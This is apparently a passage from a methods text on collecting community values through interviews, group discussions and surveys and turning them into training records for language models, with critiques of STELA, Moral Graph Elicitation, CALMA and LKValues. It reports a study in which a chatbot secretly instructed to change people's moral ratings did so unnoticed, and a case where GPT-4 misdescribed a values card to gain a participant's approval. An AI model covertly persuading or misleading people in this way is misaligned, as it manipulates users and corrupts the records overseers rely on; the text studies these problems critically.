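All of this is easier in a village than in a country. A university team probably can't get a list of every Sri Lankan adult, but two people can list 400 villagers in a few days. If nearly everyone selected agreed to answer, a random sample of 80 villagers would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 200 would reduce it to about 5.

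## Eliciting values through interviews, group discussion and questionnaires

The researcher now has her elders and a random sample of ordinary villagers, and she must decide how to put the school-fees case to them. She could interview people one at a time, bring them together for a discussion, or read everyone the same question with the same answers to choose from. Each format produces a different kind of record and affects what people are willing to say.

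### One case in three formats

Suppose she interviews the village's mediator. He says the man must pay, then asks whether the cousin's father still has his field, because a father who can sell land has no claim on his nephew. He remembers that when a man refused eight years ago, his relatives stayed away from his wedding. After forty minutes, she has a rule, an exception, a reason and a past case, all from one person.

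Interviews bring out exceptions well, but they are hard to compare. If the interviewer begins asking about land only after the mediator mentions it, she can't tell whether the people she interviewed earlier would have made the same exception. She can address this by letting each person talk freely and then asking everyone the same few questions, such as when the man in the case would not have to pay and who in the village would disagree. This makes each interview longer, and she has to revisit people whenever she adds a question.

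Next, the researcher brings eight villagers together. A farmer says the man must pay. A mother asks who will then pay for his own child, and somebody suggests that he pay half now and half after the harvest. Most people nod. She now has a compromise that perhaps nobody had in mind at the start, along with the arguments people will make in front of their neighbours. But the villagers heard one another before they nodded, so she can't count the nods as independent votes.

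For the questionnaire, she asks 80 adults: "This year the man can pay his cousin's fees or his own child's, but not both. Which should he pay?" Thirty-six choose the cousin's, 38 choose his own child's and six don't know. She can calculate a margin of error for these figures, which she couldn't do for the discussion. But the respondents couldn't answer "half now" or ask about the field. Some of the 38 may have imagined that the cousin's father had land to sell, in which case they agree with the mediator.

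### STELA and the chatbot conversations

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used group discussions in *STELA* to learn how people from four groups in the United States thought a chatbot should behave. The Google DeepMind team recruited 12 women, nine Latina/o/x people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each group had two 90-minute online sessions, with four to six people in each session.

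Participants reacted to short conversations between a user and a chatbot rather than having to list their values. The team asked experts on hateful speech for themes, then had a language model generate the conversations by playing both a hostile user and the chatbot. For each session, the team chose six to ten conversations that seemed neither clearly harmless nor clearly offensive.

In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a doctorate. The chatbot first says he would probably qualify, then says he wouldn't, because after five years in industry he is no longer "underprivileged". One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge and sent him to someone who could. Another worried that the reply would discourage him from continuing his education.

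Before the session, participants worked alone, rating how appropriate each conversation was on a seven-point scale and giving their reasons. After discussing each conversation, they rated it again without seeing one another's ratings. In each group's first session, the team also asked what was missing from the themes and used the replies to choose conversations for the second.

Two of the researchers then turned the participants' complaints and suggestions into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said. All four groups wanted the chatbot to be accurate, to cite sources, to avoid assumptions about the user and to show no prejudice for or against any group. Some rules came from a single group. Latina/o/x participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants objected to guesses about race based on skin colour.

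Bergman and colleagues compared these rules with rules developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the share of each set that fell into six of their ten categories.

| Kind of rule | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
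| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |

Part of the contrast probably comes from the material. Participants spent 90 minutes on conversations chosen for possible bias, so they were bound to talk about bias. Claude's rules also cover human rights and long-term dangers from AI, which never came up in the sessions. This doesn't show that the participants cared little about them, since nothing they read was about those subjects.

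The rules also don't show how many people agreed with them, because a rule entered the list if either researcher had noted it. The groups often differ by only one or two rules. For example, "impartial" accounts for five of 21 entries for the Latina/o/x participants and four of 27 for the African Americans. Bergman and colleagues say that the process was neither fully deliberative, since participants didn't have to reach agreement, nor fully participatory, since they didn't use the chatbot or write the rules. STELA is good evidence that these concerns exist and of the reasons behind them, but not of how widely they are shared.

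### A forum of 900 people

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a much larger discussion about how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, should behave. Polling firms helped recruit participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and Meta reports a sample of 887 people. Participants considered 19 ready-made proposals. They read background material, talked in groups of eight to ten on a platform with an AI moderator, and asked experts questions. They answered a survey before and after the discussion.

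Another 1,033 people took both surveys without joining any discussion. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), this control group mainly serves to show that changes in opinion come from the event. If the participants changed their opinions and the control group didn't, that month's news is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the reading or the experts.

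*Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants preferred to choose for themselves whether an agent remembers their past behaviour. They also supported agents tailored to a culture or region more than standardised ones.

It is less clear how well the sample represents these countries. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the centre that houses the Lab, refers to "representative samples of the general population", but later specifies only that the sample was representative by gender. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the forum as feedback from Meta's users, who are a different population from the general public. The discussions were in English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic, none of which is the first language of most Nigerians or South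 Africans.

The Lab recruited each country's sample separately and treats the event as five deliberations. That leaves about 177 people per country, which would give a margin of error of about 7 points if the selection were random. This is still a far better basis for a claim about opinion than STELA's 44 people in eight sessions. The forum's weakness compared with STELA is that participants responded to proposals instead of raising their own concerns.

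Only the first survey can show what the public thinks, because the forum changed the people who took part. In Turkey, for example, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. The second survey shows what similar people might think after reading about the subject and debating it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a successor forum with 503 people in India and the United States, in which companies such as Microsoft and PayPal also took part.

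### Moral Graph Elicitation, step by step

Interviews don't scale well because each one takes an hour of a trained person's time, so the Meaning Alignment Institute used a language model as the interviewer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) calls the method Moral Graph Elicitation.

They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

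Participants began by picking one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one concerned the weapons carried by rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Participants then answered questions from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, starting with what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the follow-up could be a question about what good the rule was meant to protect. If she was stuck, it could be a request for a story from her own life or about someone she admired.

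When GPT-4 had enough information, it wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant could ask for changes. Software compared the draft with existing cards, and if one seemed to express the same value, the software showed the participant that card instead.

Each participant then judged which values were wiser. Here, a second value is wiser than a first in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the second no longer needs the first, because the second clarifies it or balances it with other concerns. Each participant read three stories, written by GPT-4, about imaginary people who had moved from one card to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the context.

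To find the leading card in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A card's score depends on how many arrows point to it and on the scores of the cards they come from:

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/L(u).

Here *N* is the number of cards, the sum covers every card *u* with an arrow to *v*, *L*(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*, and *d* is usually 0.85. Suppose the village's graph has three cards. An arrow runs from "follow the family's rule" to "keep every child in the family at school", and another runs from that second card to "agree openly what each household can afford". The second and third cards each have one arrow pointing to them, so they tie if we only count arrows. If the last card's score is spread evenly over the graph, PageRank gives the three cards about 18%, 34% and 47% of the total. The third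 card scores highest because its score also reflects the first card's support for the second. Counting this indirect support assumes that people who accept both steps would also accept the jump from the first card to the third.

### What 500 Americans produced

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, matching the country on age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. After duplicates were merged, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their card's final position was fair.

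These are good results for 15 minutes of a volunteer's time, but each arrow in the graph is based on few judgements. Five hundred people reading three stories each gives 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. If only 40% of Americans would agree with an arrow, a majority of 15 randomly chosen people would still agree with it about one time in five.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values carry over to new situations. They showed participants cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time. This could mean that the values generalise well, or that the cards are too general to give much guidance on any particular question. The team had also selected cards similar to the participant's own.

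One published interview shows a more serious problem. The participant began by saying that an abortion would be murder. GPT-4 asked about her faith and wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which told the chatbot to help users follow their religious beliefs. She approved it only for Christians, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate her own.

GPT-4 told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. When she objected again, it asked her to think only about her own conversations, and she accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The transcript ends without a revised card. But the graph is meant to guide a model that talks to everyone, so she agreed to the card on the basis of a misleading description.

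Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success because it went beyond a slogan and identified what the woman pays attention to when she makes choices. They may be right, but the card omits her judgement about abortion and the limit she put on it, so a reader of the graph would misunderstand her views.

### Do expert values rise to the top?

Klingefjord and colleagues claim that their process often brings "expert" values to the top without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. If so, a researcher could skip much of the work of finding elders.

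Their evidence comes from the abortion question, where they treated relevant experience as a sign of expertise. They had a language model search the transcripts for people who said they had had or considered an abortion. It found 60 conversations, which contained 20 different values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the conversations. It rose in the PageRank order as the graph took in more participants' judgements, but fell slightly when the team ranked values by direct votes instead.

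One value on one question is too little evidence to say "often". About 47 of the 60 experienced participants expressed some other value, so a proper test would track those values too and compare the 60 with everyone else. If 22% of people without this experience also arrived at Informed Autonomy, it is a popular value rather than a sign of expertise.

The definition also makes the test easier to pass. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value "expert" if someone with relevant experience expressed it, which would cover all 20. If the 85 values were spread evenly over the three questions, about 28 would belong to the abortion question, and about 70% of those would count as expert. An expert value could then easily rank first by chance.

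Another explanation is that GPT-4, which wrote the stories that participants judged, may write more persuasively about autonomy than about obedience. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is open to bias from the model, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

The school-fees case would allow a fairer test. Villagers would first name their experts on family disputes, and the researcher would keep the list out of the process. Everyone would then contribute values on several disputes and judge stories that people had written in both directions. If the experts' values ranked no higher than other people's, the claim would fail. For now, the method is a promising way to collect reasons, but it is not a substitute for choosing elders.

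### When the interviewer is a model

A model interviewer can also change the values it is meant to record. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral everyday wrongs were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings and four with one that kept to neutral subjects.

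The persuasive chatbot raised ratings below 5 and lowered ratings above 5. Among the 26 people who had cases of both kinds, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1. These changes were still there two weeks later. Ratings hardly moved after the neutral conversations. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues conclude that participants hadn't noticed the persuasion.

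Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer a second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Averaging high and low ratings, as in the neutral condition, would hide this shift. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation. The experiment also doesn't show that a chatbot told to listen would change anyone's mind, but GPT-4 did more than listen when it persuaded the Christian participant.

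A builder who uses a model as interviewer should therefore record each person's verdict before the conversation and ask for it again afterwards. A community member should read some of the transcripts and compare them with the resulting records. These checks use up some of the time the model saves, but the whole process will still take less time than interviewing 500 people by hand.

### CALMA: letting a group choose the dimensions

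In all these projects, someone other than the participants chose what they would respond to. CALMA gives participants more of that choice. Soni and colleagues tried it on the history chatbot mentioned earlier, with 11 MIT students and 15 professionals from India.

First, the participants learned to label text, using examples from an unrelated subject so that these wouldn't suggest answers. They then talked to the chatbot about whatever they liked. The MIT students asked about subjects such as the assassination of Malcolm X, and the Indian group about colonial rule and Kashmir. Next, the participants labelled the chatbot's replies with any values they saw in them and sorted the labels into groups. The labels for one reply about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased".

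Finally, each group met to discuss the labels. Everyone presented their top three before the open discussion, so nobody had to start by responding to the most confident speaker. The group then agreed on a set of dimensions and defined them. Afterwards, each person privately rated how much they agreed with the definitions.

The MIT group produced six dimensions, including cultural context, variety of sources, and willingness to admit ignorance. The Indian group produced 11, including whether an answer is preachy, whether it corrects a false premise in the question, and which school of thought it follows. Both groups included empathy and how difficult an answer is to read.

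The Indian group listed 11 values and the MIT group listed 6, but this doesn't mean the Indian group's values were more complex. The Indian group had 12 people, met online and lost time to technical problems, while the MIT group had only six students and met in person. The Indian list also has more overlap. For example, "specificity" and "completeness" both require an answer to cover all the key aspects of a subject.

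A dimension identifies what to look at in an answer without specifying what the answer should be. The villagers might decide to judge a chatbot's advice on whether it shames the man and whether it recognises the right relatives. Hill and River, the two clans, could agree on both dimensions and still disagree about who the right relatives are. The researcher would need to interview people in each clan to find out who they think the right relatives are.

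### Stories, proverbs and past disputes

All these methods depend on people's willingness to discuss moral questions in the abstract or with a stranger. In some places, a direct question about values will seem odd, and asking an elder to justify a rule may sound like a challenge. A researcher can usually learn more by asking for a story.

A past dispute is often the best place to start. The interviewer can ask a village mediator to describe the last quarrel over school fees, including who spoke, what they decided and whether the decision was followed, rather than ask him what matters in family life. His account shows how the village applied the rule when it cost someone money. But mediators hear the quarrels that families couldn't settle quietly, so these cases will make the custom look harsher or more contested than it is. Talking to a few families who settled their own disputes helps correct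 this. The interviewer also has to remove identifying details, which is difficult in a village where everyone remembers the quarrel.

Proverbs are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a tradition often has proverbs on both sides of a question. In English, "blood is thicker than water" supports the cousin and "charity begins at home" supports the man's own child. The researcher has to ask when someone would say the proverb, to whom, and when it would be wrong to say it, because she can't infer a rule from the saying alone.

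Unfinished stories let people discuss a case without accusing a real person. Storytellers in parts of West Africa already use dilemma tales, which end with a question for the audience to argue about. The school-fees case would suit this form. But people may enjoy arguing for an answer they wouldn't act on.

Role-playing games take this further by having people make choices. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes one such method and applies it to privacy.

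The researchers watch people play through moral dilemmas and then discuss the choices with them in a group. A language model helps write a moral profile of each player. The researchers then check whether each profile predicts the player's choices in new scenarios. The same check would work for interviews. If the mediator's rule and exceptions don't predict how he would settle a new quarrel, the researcher has missed something.

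### Deference, politeness and the person asking

When elders and younger people sit in the same group, the younger ones may keep quiet or agree with the elders. The researcher can measure this by having everyone answer privately before and after the discussion, as in STELA. Suppose five of her eight villagers privately say "pay" and three say "his own child". An elder speaks first, and all eight then vote "pay" in a show of hands. If the same three still privately say "his own child" afterwards, they went along with the elder without being persuaded. If all eight privately say "pay", he may have persuaded them.

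People who can't write can answer secretly by dropping coloured beads into a bag. This takes about ten minutes per case, and some elders may find secret answers insulting. The researcher can also hold separate groups for younger people and for women, but this takes more sessions, and the groups never hear each other's arguments. Both methods are meant to limit deference, but deference is useful evidence for a claim about a tradition because it shows whose word people treat as final.

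Answers can also depend on who asks the questions. A River woman may tell a Hill interviewer what Hill people want to hear. If each interviewer conducts *m* interviews, and differences between interviewers account for a share ρ of the variation in answers, the effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With four interviewers, 200 interviews and a ρ of only 0.02, the effective sample size is about 101. Using eight interviewers raises it to about 135, but the researcher has to train twice as many people. Assigning interviewers at random lets her estimate the effect. When one language model conducts every interview, this calculation can't detect its influence because there is no other interviewer to compare it with.

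People may agree with almost anything out of politeness, as the Google speech project's warning about "gratuitous concurrence" suggests. Suppose a fifth of villagers agree with any statement a visitor reads out, while 40% of the rest think the man must pay and 60% think he may put his own child first. Then 52% will agree with the first statement and 68% with the second. These add up to 120% because the polite fifth agree with both. The visitor can detect this by reading each statement to a random half of the sample, though this leaves fewer answers to each. Asking villagers to choose between the two actions is usually simpler.

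For sensitive questions, such as whether someone has secretly sent less money than the family asked for, an interviewer can use a coin. Each person tosses it out of the interviewer's sight, says "yes" if it lands on heads, and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. If 65% say yes, the true figure is about (65 − 50)/0.5, or 30%. Nobody can tell whether a person said "yes" because of the coin or because it was true. But with 200 people sampled from a large population, the margin of error rises from about 6 points to 13, and some people won't trust the coin to hide their answer.

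Examples can also steer people's answers. If an interviewer illustrates "a value" with helping kin, she will hear a lot about kin. CALMA avoids this by using an unrelated subject for its examples, but participants may then not understand the task. Some of Soni and colleagues' participants began with labels such as "summary" and "introduction", and moved on to values only after the team improved the training.

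### Translation and scales

The word "cousin" in the school-fees case would be hard to translate into many languages. Some use the same word for a brother and a father's brother's son, but a different word for a mother's brother's son. Choosing the first word makes the duty sound stronger, while choosing the second may remove it. "Should" is also hard to translate, because a language may distinguish what is wise from what is owed.

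In back-translation, one person translates the question and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. If "cousin" comes back as "brother", the researcher knows there is a problem. But a clumsy word-for-word translation can still come back matching the original, because the second translator recognises the English behind it, so the researcher should also ask several villagers to explain the question in their own words. These checks add a few days and another translator's fee for each language. If the work is mainly for the village, it is better to write the question in the village's language first and then translate it into English for the dataset.

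Even a good translation doesn't guarantee that a scale means the same thing in both languages. People may avoid "very wrong" in one language because it sounds like a curse. Statisticians often describe an answer as

answer = τ + λ × attitude + error,

where τ is the starting point of the scale and λ is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude. Suppose speakers of two languages feel the same about a man who refuses to pay, but τ is 0.6 lower in the second language. Their average ratings might be 4.0 and 3.4 out of 5, and the researcher would report a moral difference that doesn't exist. Testing whether τ and λ match requires several questions about the same value and usually a few hundred people in each language.

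A cheaper check is to ask everyone to rate two fixed comparison stories, one about a man who gambled away his cousin's fees and one about a man who paid them a week late. If these average 5.0 and 3.0 in the first language and 4.4 and 2.4 in the second, the refusal falls halfway between them in both, and the gap between the languages probably comes from the scale. However, this assumes that both groups judge the comparison stories alike, and their moral views of those stories may differ too. She could also give bilingual people one version or the other at random, though they may be more educated or more urban than everyone else. Asking people to choose between two actions avoids most of these problems, but doesn't show how strongly they feel.

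### Matching the format to the claim

| What the builder wants to claim | Main format | Useful addition | What the format can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How judgements are distributed in a population | The same question, put privately to a probability sample | Interviews beforehand, to find the answers people would give | The conditions and reasons behind each answer |
| What a population might think after hearing the arguments | Private surveys before and after group discussion | A control group that takes both surveys | What the population thinks now |
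| What a tradition holds | Separate interviews with elders and practitioners, based on past disputes | A discussion among them about the cases on which they differ | How many members agree |
| Which concerns or dimensions matter to a group | Open discussion of real examples, as in STELA or CALMA | Examples that the participants choose themselves | How common each concern is, or what answer is right |
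| That a community has authorised the values | A decision under the community's own procedures | Discussion and interviews before the decision | Authority, however many people take part |

Interviews should usually come before the survey, as Tremblay recommended, with a group discussion of the disagreements in between. The researcher would then turn the mediator's remark about the field into two survey questions, one about a father with land to sell and one about a father without any. If she had started with the questionnaire, she would have collected 80 answers to a question that the village's mediator wouldn't answer without knowing more.

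## Turning answers into training records

The researcher now has 40 minutes of the mediator's talk, notes from a group discussion and 80 answers to a questionnaire. Somebody has to turn these into training records before a model can learn much from them, and every step can lose something the speaker thought important.

### From a recording to a coded statement

A transcript can omit a condition that a judgment depends on. A village mediator might say that a man must pay, pause, and then ask about a field. A transcriber who tidies up the speech may leave out the question, and readers won't know that the verdict depended on the answer. Speech-recognition software is faster, but in a language with few recordings to train on, it may replace a kin term with a common word that sounds similar. Researchers can reduce these errors by transcribing in the language the mediator spoke, leaving kin terms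 untranslated, and asking a villager to listen to the recording and check every passage that contains a rule.

She then codes the transcript by attaching short labels to passages so that she can find and compare them. Her codes might include "duty to father's brother's children" and "exception: land to sell". Each passage also needs a label for the kind of statement it is, so that a preference doesn't enter the dataset as a norm.

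She can take her codes from an existing list of values or build them from the transcripts. An existing list makes the village easier to compare with other places, but a coder would have to file the mediator's remark about land under something like "family" or "fairness", and neither label would show that it is an exception. Codes built from the transcripts fit better but take longer, and two coders may build different sets. It helps if two people code the same few transcripts separately and settle their differences before coding the rest.

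Software can do some of the coding. In *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) asked 107 volunteers from Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria to write down stereotypes they knew, so that developers could test whether models repeat them. Stereotypes differ from ethical values, but coding them is a similar problem. A program split each reply into a group and an attribute, so "teachers tend to be patient" became "teachers" and "patient". People had to step in for about 5% of the replies. One difficult reply was "They always have to be right", which doesn't name a group.

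A second program scored how similar the attributes were in meaning and grouped those that scored above 0.55, as long as they were all positive or all negative. One of the published groups contains "strong", "mentally strong", "strong faith" and "strong headed". Reviewers who knew the three countries had checked the groups, and Le Beux and colleagues present this one as a typical example. Merging such attributes does little harm when counting common themes. It could be serious in a dataset of ethical values, because a program of this kind would probably group "he must pay" with "he must pay if he can".

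### A bad record and a good one

The researcher could turn the mediator's interview into either of these records.

| | Bad record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A man's cousin needs school fees. | A man from the Hill clan earns a wage in the city. This year he can pay the fees of his own child or of his father's brother's son, but not both. His father's brother has no land to sell. |
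| Judgement | He should pay. | He must pay for his father's brother's son. |
| Exceptions | None | The duty lapses if the father's brother has land he could sell. In the River clan, it falls first on the boy's mother's brother. |
| Reason | Family comes first. | "His father's brother would have done it for him," in the speaker's words. |
| Who said so | Not stated | The village mediator, describing Hill's custom. Three of the 20 elders disagreed. |
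| Kind of claim | Not stated | What Hill's tradition holds, not what most villagers think |
| Permitted use | Not stated | The village's own chatbot. Any other use needs a new decision by the council. |

Of the 20 elders, 17 would accept the verdict in the bad record, so the record isn't false. But a model trained on it will probably give the same advice to a River man and to a man whose uncle owns three fields.

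The good record won't prevent this unless the researcher puts its contents into the text the model trains on. Exceptions stored in a column that the training software doesn't read have no effect. She should therefore write several training examples from the record. In the first, the uncle has no land and the man must pay. The second is identical except that the uncle has land to sell, so the man needn't pay. Another covers a River family. In a fourth, the user gives hardly any details, and the right reply is to ask which relative needs the money and whether the boy's father has land.

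If the verdict can depend on the man's clan, his uncle's land, whether he can afford both sets of fees and whether the boy is in his final year, there are 16 possible situations. The mediator's interview may have settled five of them. If the researcher worked out the other 11 from his rule, her guesses would look exactly like his judgements. She can instead ask him about those 11, which might take another hour of his time, or leave them out.

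Each training example should carry the number of the interview it came from, and any translated or rewritten version should keep that number. Without that number, researchers couldn't find all of an interviewee's material if they withdrew permission, or check a doubtful record against the transcript.

### Does coding strip away the context?

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) would probably object to the good record too. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, they argue that treating culture as data removes the context that gives it meaning. They use an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message. Geertz called an account that explains such differences "thick description". In the village, a man who sends his uncle no money may be broke, or he may be telling his uncle that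 he no longer considers him family. A record containing only "he didn't pay" doesn't distinguish between the two.

They conclude that whether a model fits a culture can only be judged in a particular conversation, because it depends on what the user meant and how the user understands the reply. A model could therefore score 90% on a cultural test without reflecting the culture's depth.

The objection is strong against the bad record and against datasets of facts such as "Singaporeans value being on time". It is weaker against the good record, which includes the relationship, the man's means and the reason for the duty. The good record still leaves out a lot, such as whose wedding the relatives once stayed away from and why people lower their voices when they mention it. But a villager who explains the custom to a newcomer also leaves things out. An omission matters if the missing detail would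 change the advice, and the mediator can say whether it would.

Orlowski and colleagues still want developers to collect good data, but for a narrow context, and then to study how people actually use the model. A dataset about money between relatives in one village is close to what they recommend. They didn't train or test a model, so the essay can't show how much their approach would improve the advice.

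### From 40 values to 150,000 records

LKValues, the Sri Lankan project, covers a whole country and far more subjects. Its survey produced 40 values. To turn these into training records, Muthugala and colleagues took 73,068 English-language news reports published in Sri Lanka between 2009 and 2023. They chose five to ten keywords for each value, including "filial piety" and "extended family interdependence" for family. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled 46,717 of the reports with a value.

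They had tested eight models for this job on 100 reports that two Sri Lankans had labelled. They chose GPT-5-Mini because it returned a usable answer 99% of the time, but they don't report how often its labels matched the two people's.

GPT-5-Mini also wrote the records. The instructions described the model as "a Sri Lankan cultural expert" and asked for a one-sentence situation drawn from the report, the value, and a short explanation connecting them. The model wrote about 150,000 records in English, roughly three per labelled report. Google Translate then translated each one into Sinhala, using a fixed glossary for the names of the values.

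The instructions ruled out "violates", so every explanation had to state that the situation supports the value. In one published record, a university enforces court orders and calls in the police to deal with a student siege, and the explanation given is that this supports the Sri Lankan value of authority. A student might object that it violated self-expression, which 78% of the survey's respondents had endorsed, compared with 66% for authority. The format cannot record that objection, and Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that the format limits how well the data cover conflicts between values.

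The school-fees case would have the same problem. If one news report described a man who paid his cousin's fees and another described a man who put his own child first, both could become records that support "family". A model trained on the two would learn to praise whichever choice a man had made, but not how to advise him before he chose.

The 205 survey respondents contributed to the records only through a majority verdict on each of 51 value names. Even those verdicts had less effect than one would expect. Eight of the 11 rejected values stayed on the keyword list, and the other three (democracy, humanity and anti-corruption) appear there as keywords for other values. The records may still be sensible, but they show how GPT-5-Mini connected the news with a list of words, not how Sri Lankans would judge the events.

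### What an audit of 100 records can show

Three Sri Lankan annotators checked samples of the work. Each chose a value for the same 100 news reports, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. They also looked at 100 finished records. Their agreement was 0.82 on whether the value fitted the situation and 0.75 on whether the explanation was adequate.

These figures show that the annotators mostly agreed with one another, not that they found the records correct. Kappa would have been 1 even if all three had rejected the same 20 explanations and accepted the other 80.

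Suppose they had found no errors at all. If a share *e* of the 150,000 records is wrong, the chance that 100 random records contain no errors is

(1 − *e*)<sup>100</sup>.

When *e* is 3%, this comes to about 5%. A clean audit of 100 records therefore rules out error rates above roughly 3% with 95% confidence, but 3% of 150,000 is 4,500 bad records. If the annotators had found five errors, the true rate could be as high as 10%, or about 15,000 records. To lower the upper limit to 450 bad records, they would have to check 1,000 records and find no errors.

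An audit can also miss errors concentrated in one value. With 40 values and 100 records, the sample contains two or three records per value on average. If all of GPT-5-Mini's records for one value were wrong, and they made up a fortieth of the dataset, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 8% of the time. Checking a fixed number of records for every value would solve this, although checking 50 for each would mean reading 2,000.

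For the Sinhala half, the team translated 500 records back into English and compared them with the originals. The average similarity was 0.86, but a minority of the translations could still be bad. For example, 450 records at 0.92 and 50 at 0.32 would average 0.86. If the school-fees records were needed in two languages, the lowest-scoring translations would be worth reading first.

### What the fine-tuned models learned

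Muthugala and colleagues also built a test of 1,000 questions. They adapted 491 from Sri Lankan school examinations, and Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, generated the other 509 under human supervision. Each question comes with two statements, and the model has to mark the first, the second, both or neither as justifiable. In one question, a colleague has been spreading false rumours about you, and the two statements describe spreading a rumour about him and speaking to him calmly in private.

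They then trained three small models on the records, mixed with 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala. They trained one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, in two ways, once by changing all of its internal numbers and once with LoRA, a method that takes less computing power because it trains only a small set of added numbers. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after training.

| Model and method | English before | English after | Sinhala before | Sinhala after |
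|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, full training | 0.729 | 0.925 | 0.491 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.491 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 0.726 | 0.736 | 0.563 | 0.735 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 0.813 | 0.730 | 0.655 | 0.408 |

The Qwen models improved, but not all of the improvement has to do with values. The paper also reports macro-F1, a score that gives the four possible answers equal importance. If one answer is correct for 74% of the questions, a model that always gives that answer gets 0.74 for accuracy, but its macro-F1 is only

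¼ × (2 × 0.74)/(1 + 0.74) ≈ 0.21.

In English, the trained Qwen3.5-9B had an accuracy of 0.736 and a macro-F1 of 0.213, nearly the same as before training. A model would get scores like these if it gave almost the same answer every time.

The same explanation could account for Qwen3.5-9B's progress in Sinhala, where it may only have learned to reply in the right format. Before training, 25.5% of its replies were invalid. A model that gave the most common answer in all other cases would score about 0.55, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.563. After training, only 1.6% of its replies were invalid, so giving the most common answer in the remaining cases would score 0.73, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.735.

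Full training of the 4B model produced a more convincing result. Its English accuracy rose to 0.925, with a macro-F1 of at least 0.84, so it was clearly distinguishing the four answers. But some of the improvement may have come from the general Sinhala instructions. The paper doesn't include a model trained on those alone, so it's unclear how much the value records contributed.

Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, did worse on the test in both languages after training. Muthugala and colleagues attribute this to the training recipe and to the difference between the two tasks, since the model is trained to write explanations but tested on choosing between statements. That is plausible, because training raised annotators' average rating of the model's English explanations from 5.33 to 8.80 out of 10. Although Aya-Expanse was trained only on "supports", its most common new mistake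 on the test was to reject both statements when one was right. A good score for explanations may not carry over to advice, so a builder who wants a model to give advice should test it on advice.

### A high score without local training

Google's Gemma-4-31B, which had no training on LKValues, got the best result on the test. It answered 95.3% of the questions correctly and did slightly better in Sinhala than in English.

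The team tested every model under two sets of instructions. In one, they told the model to answer according to "Sri Lankan Sinhalese Buddhist customs" and norms, which leaves out the country's Hindus, Muslims and Christians. In the other, they told it to rely on universal human values such as fairness and compassion. In English, Gemma got 96.0% right with the Sinhalese Buddhist instructions and 94.3% with the universal ones. This small difference suggests that not many of the questions had one answer in Sri Lanka and another elsewhere.

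The test therefore seems to measure local values only slightly, since people almost anywhere would prefer a calm talk to a second false rumour. Gemma's score has other possible explanations, though none would make the test a better measure of local values. The model may have recognised the Sri Lankan setting from the questions and ignored the instructions. It may have seen some of the examination questions in its initial training. And because another Google model wrote half of the test, the two models may have similar patterns that make the answers easier to guess.

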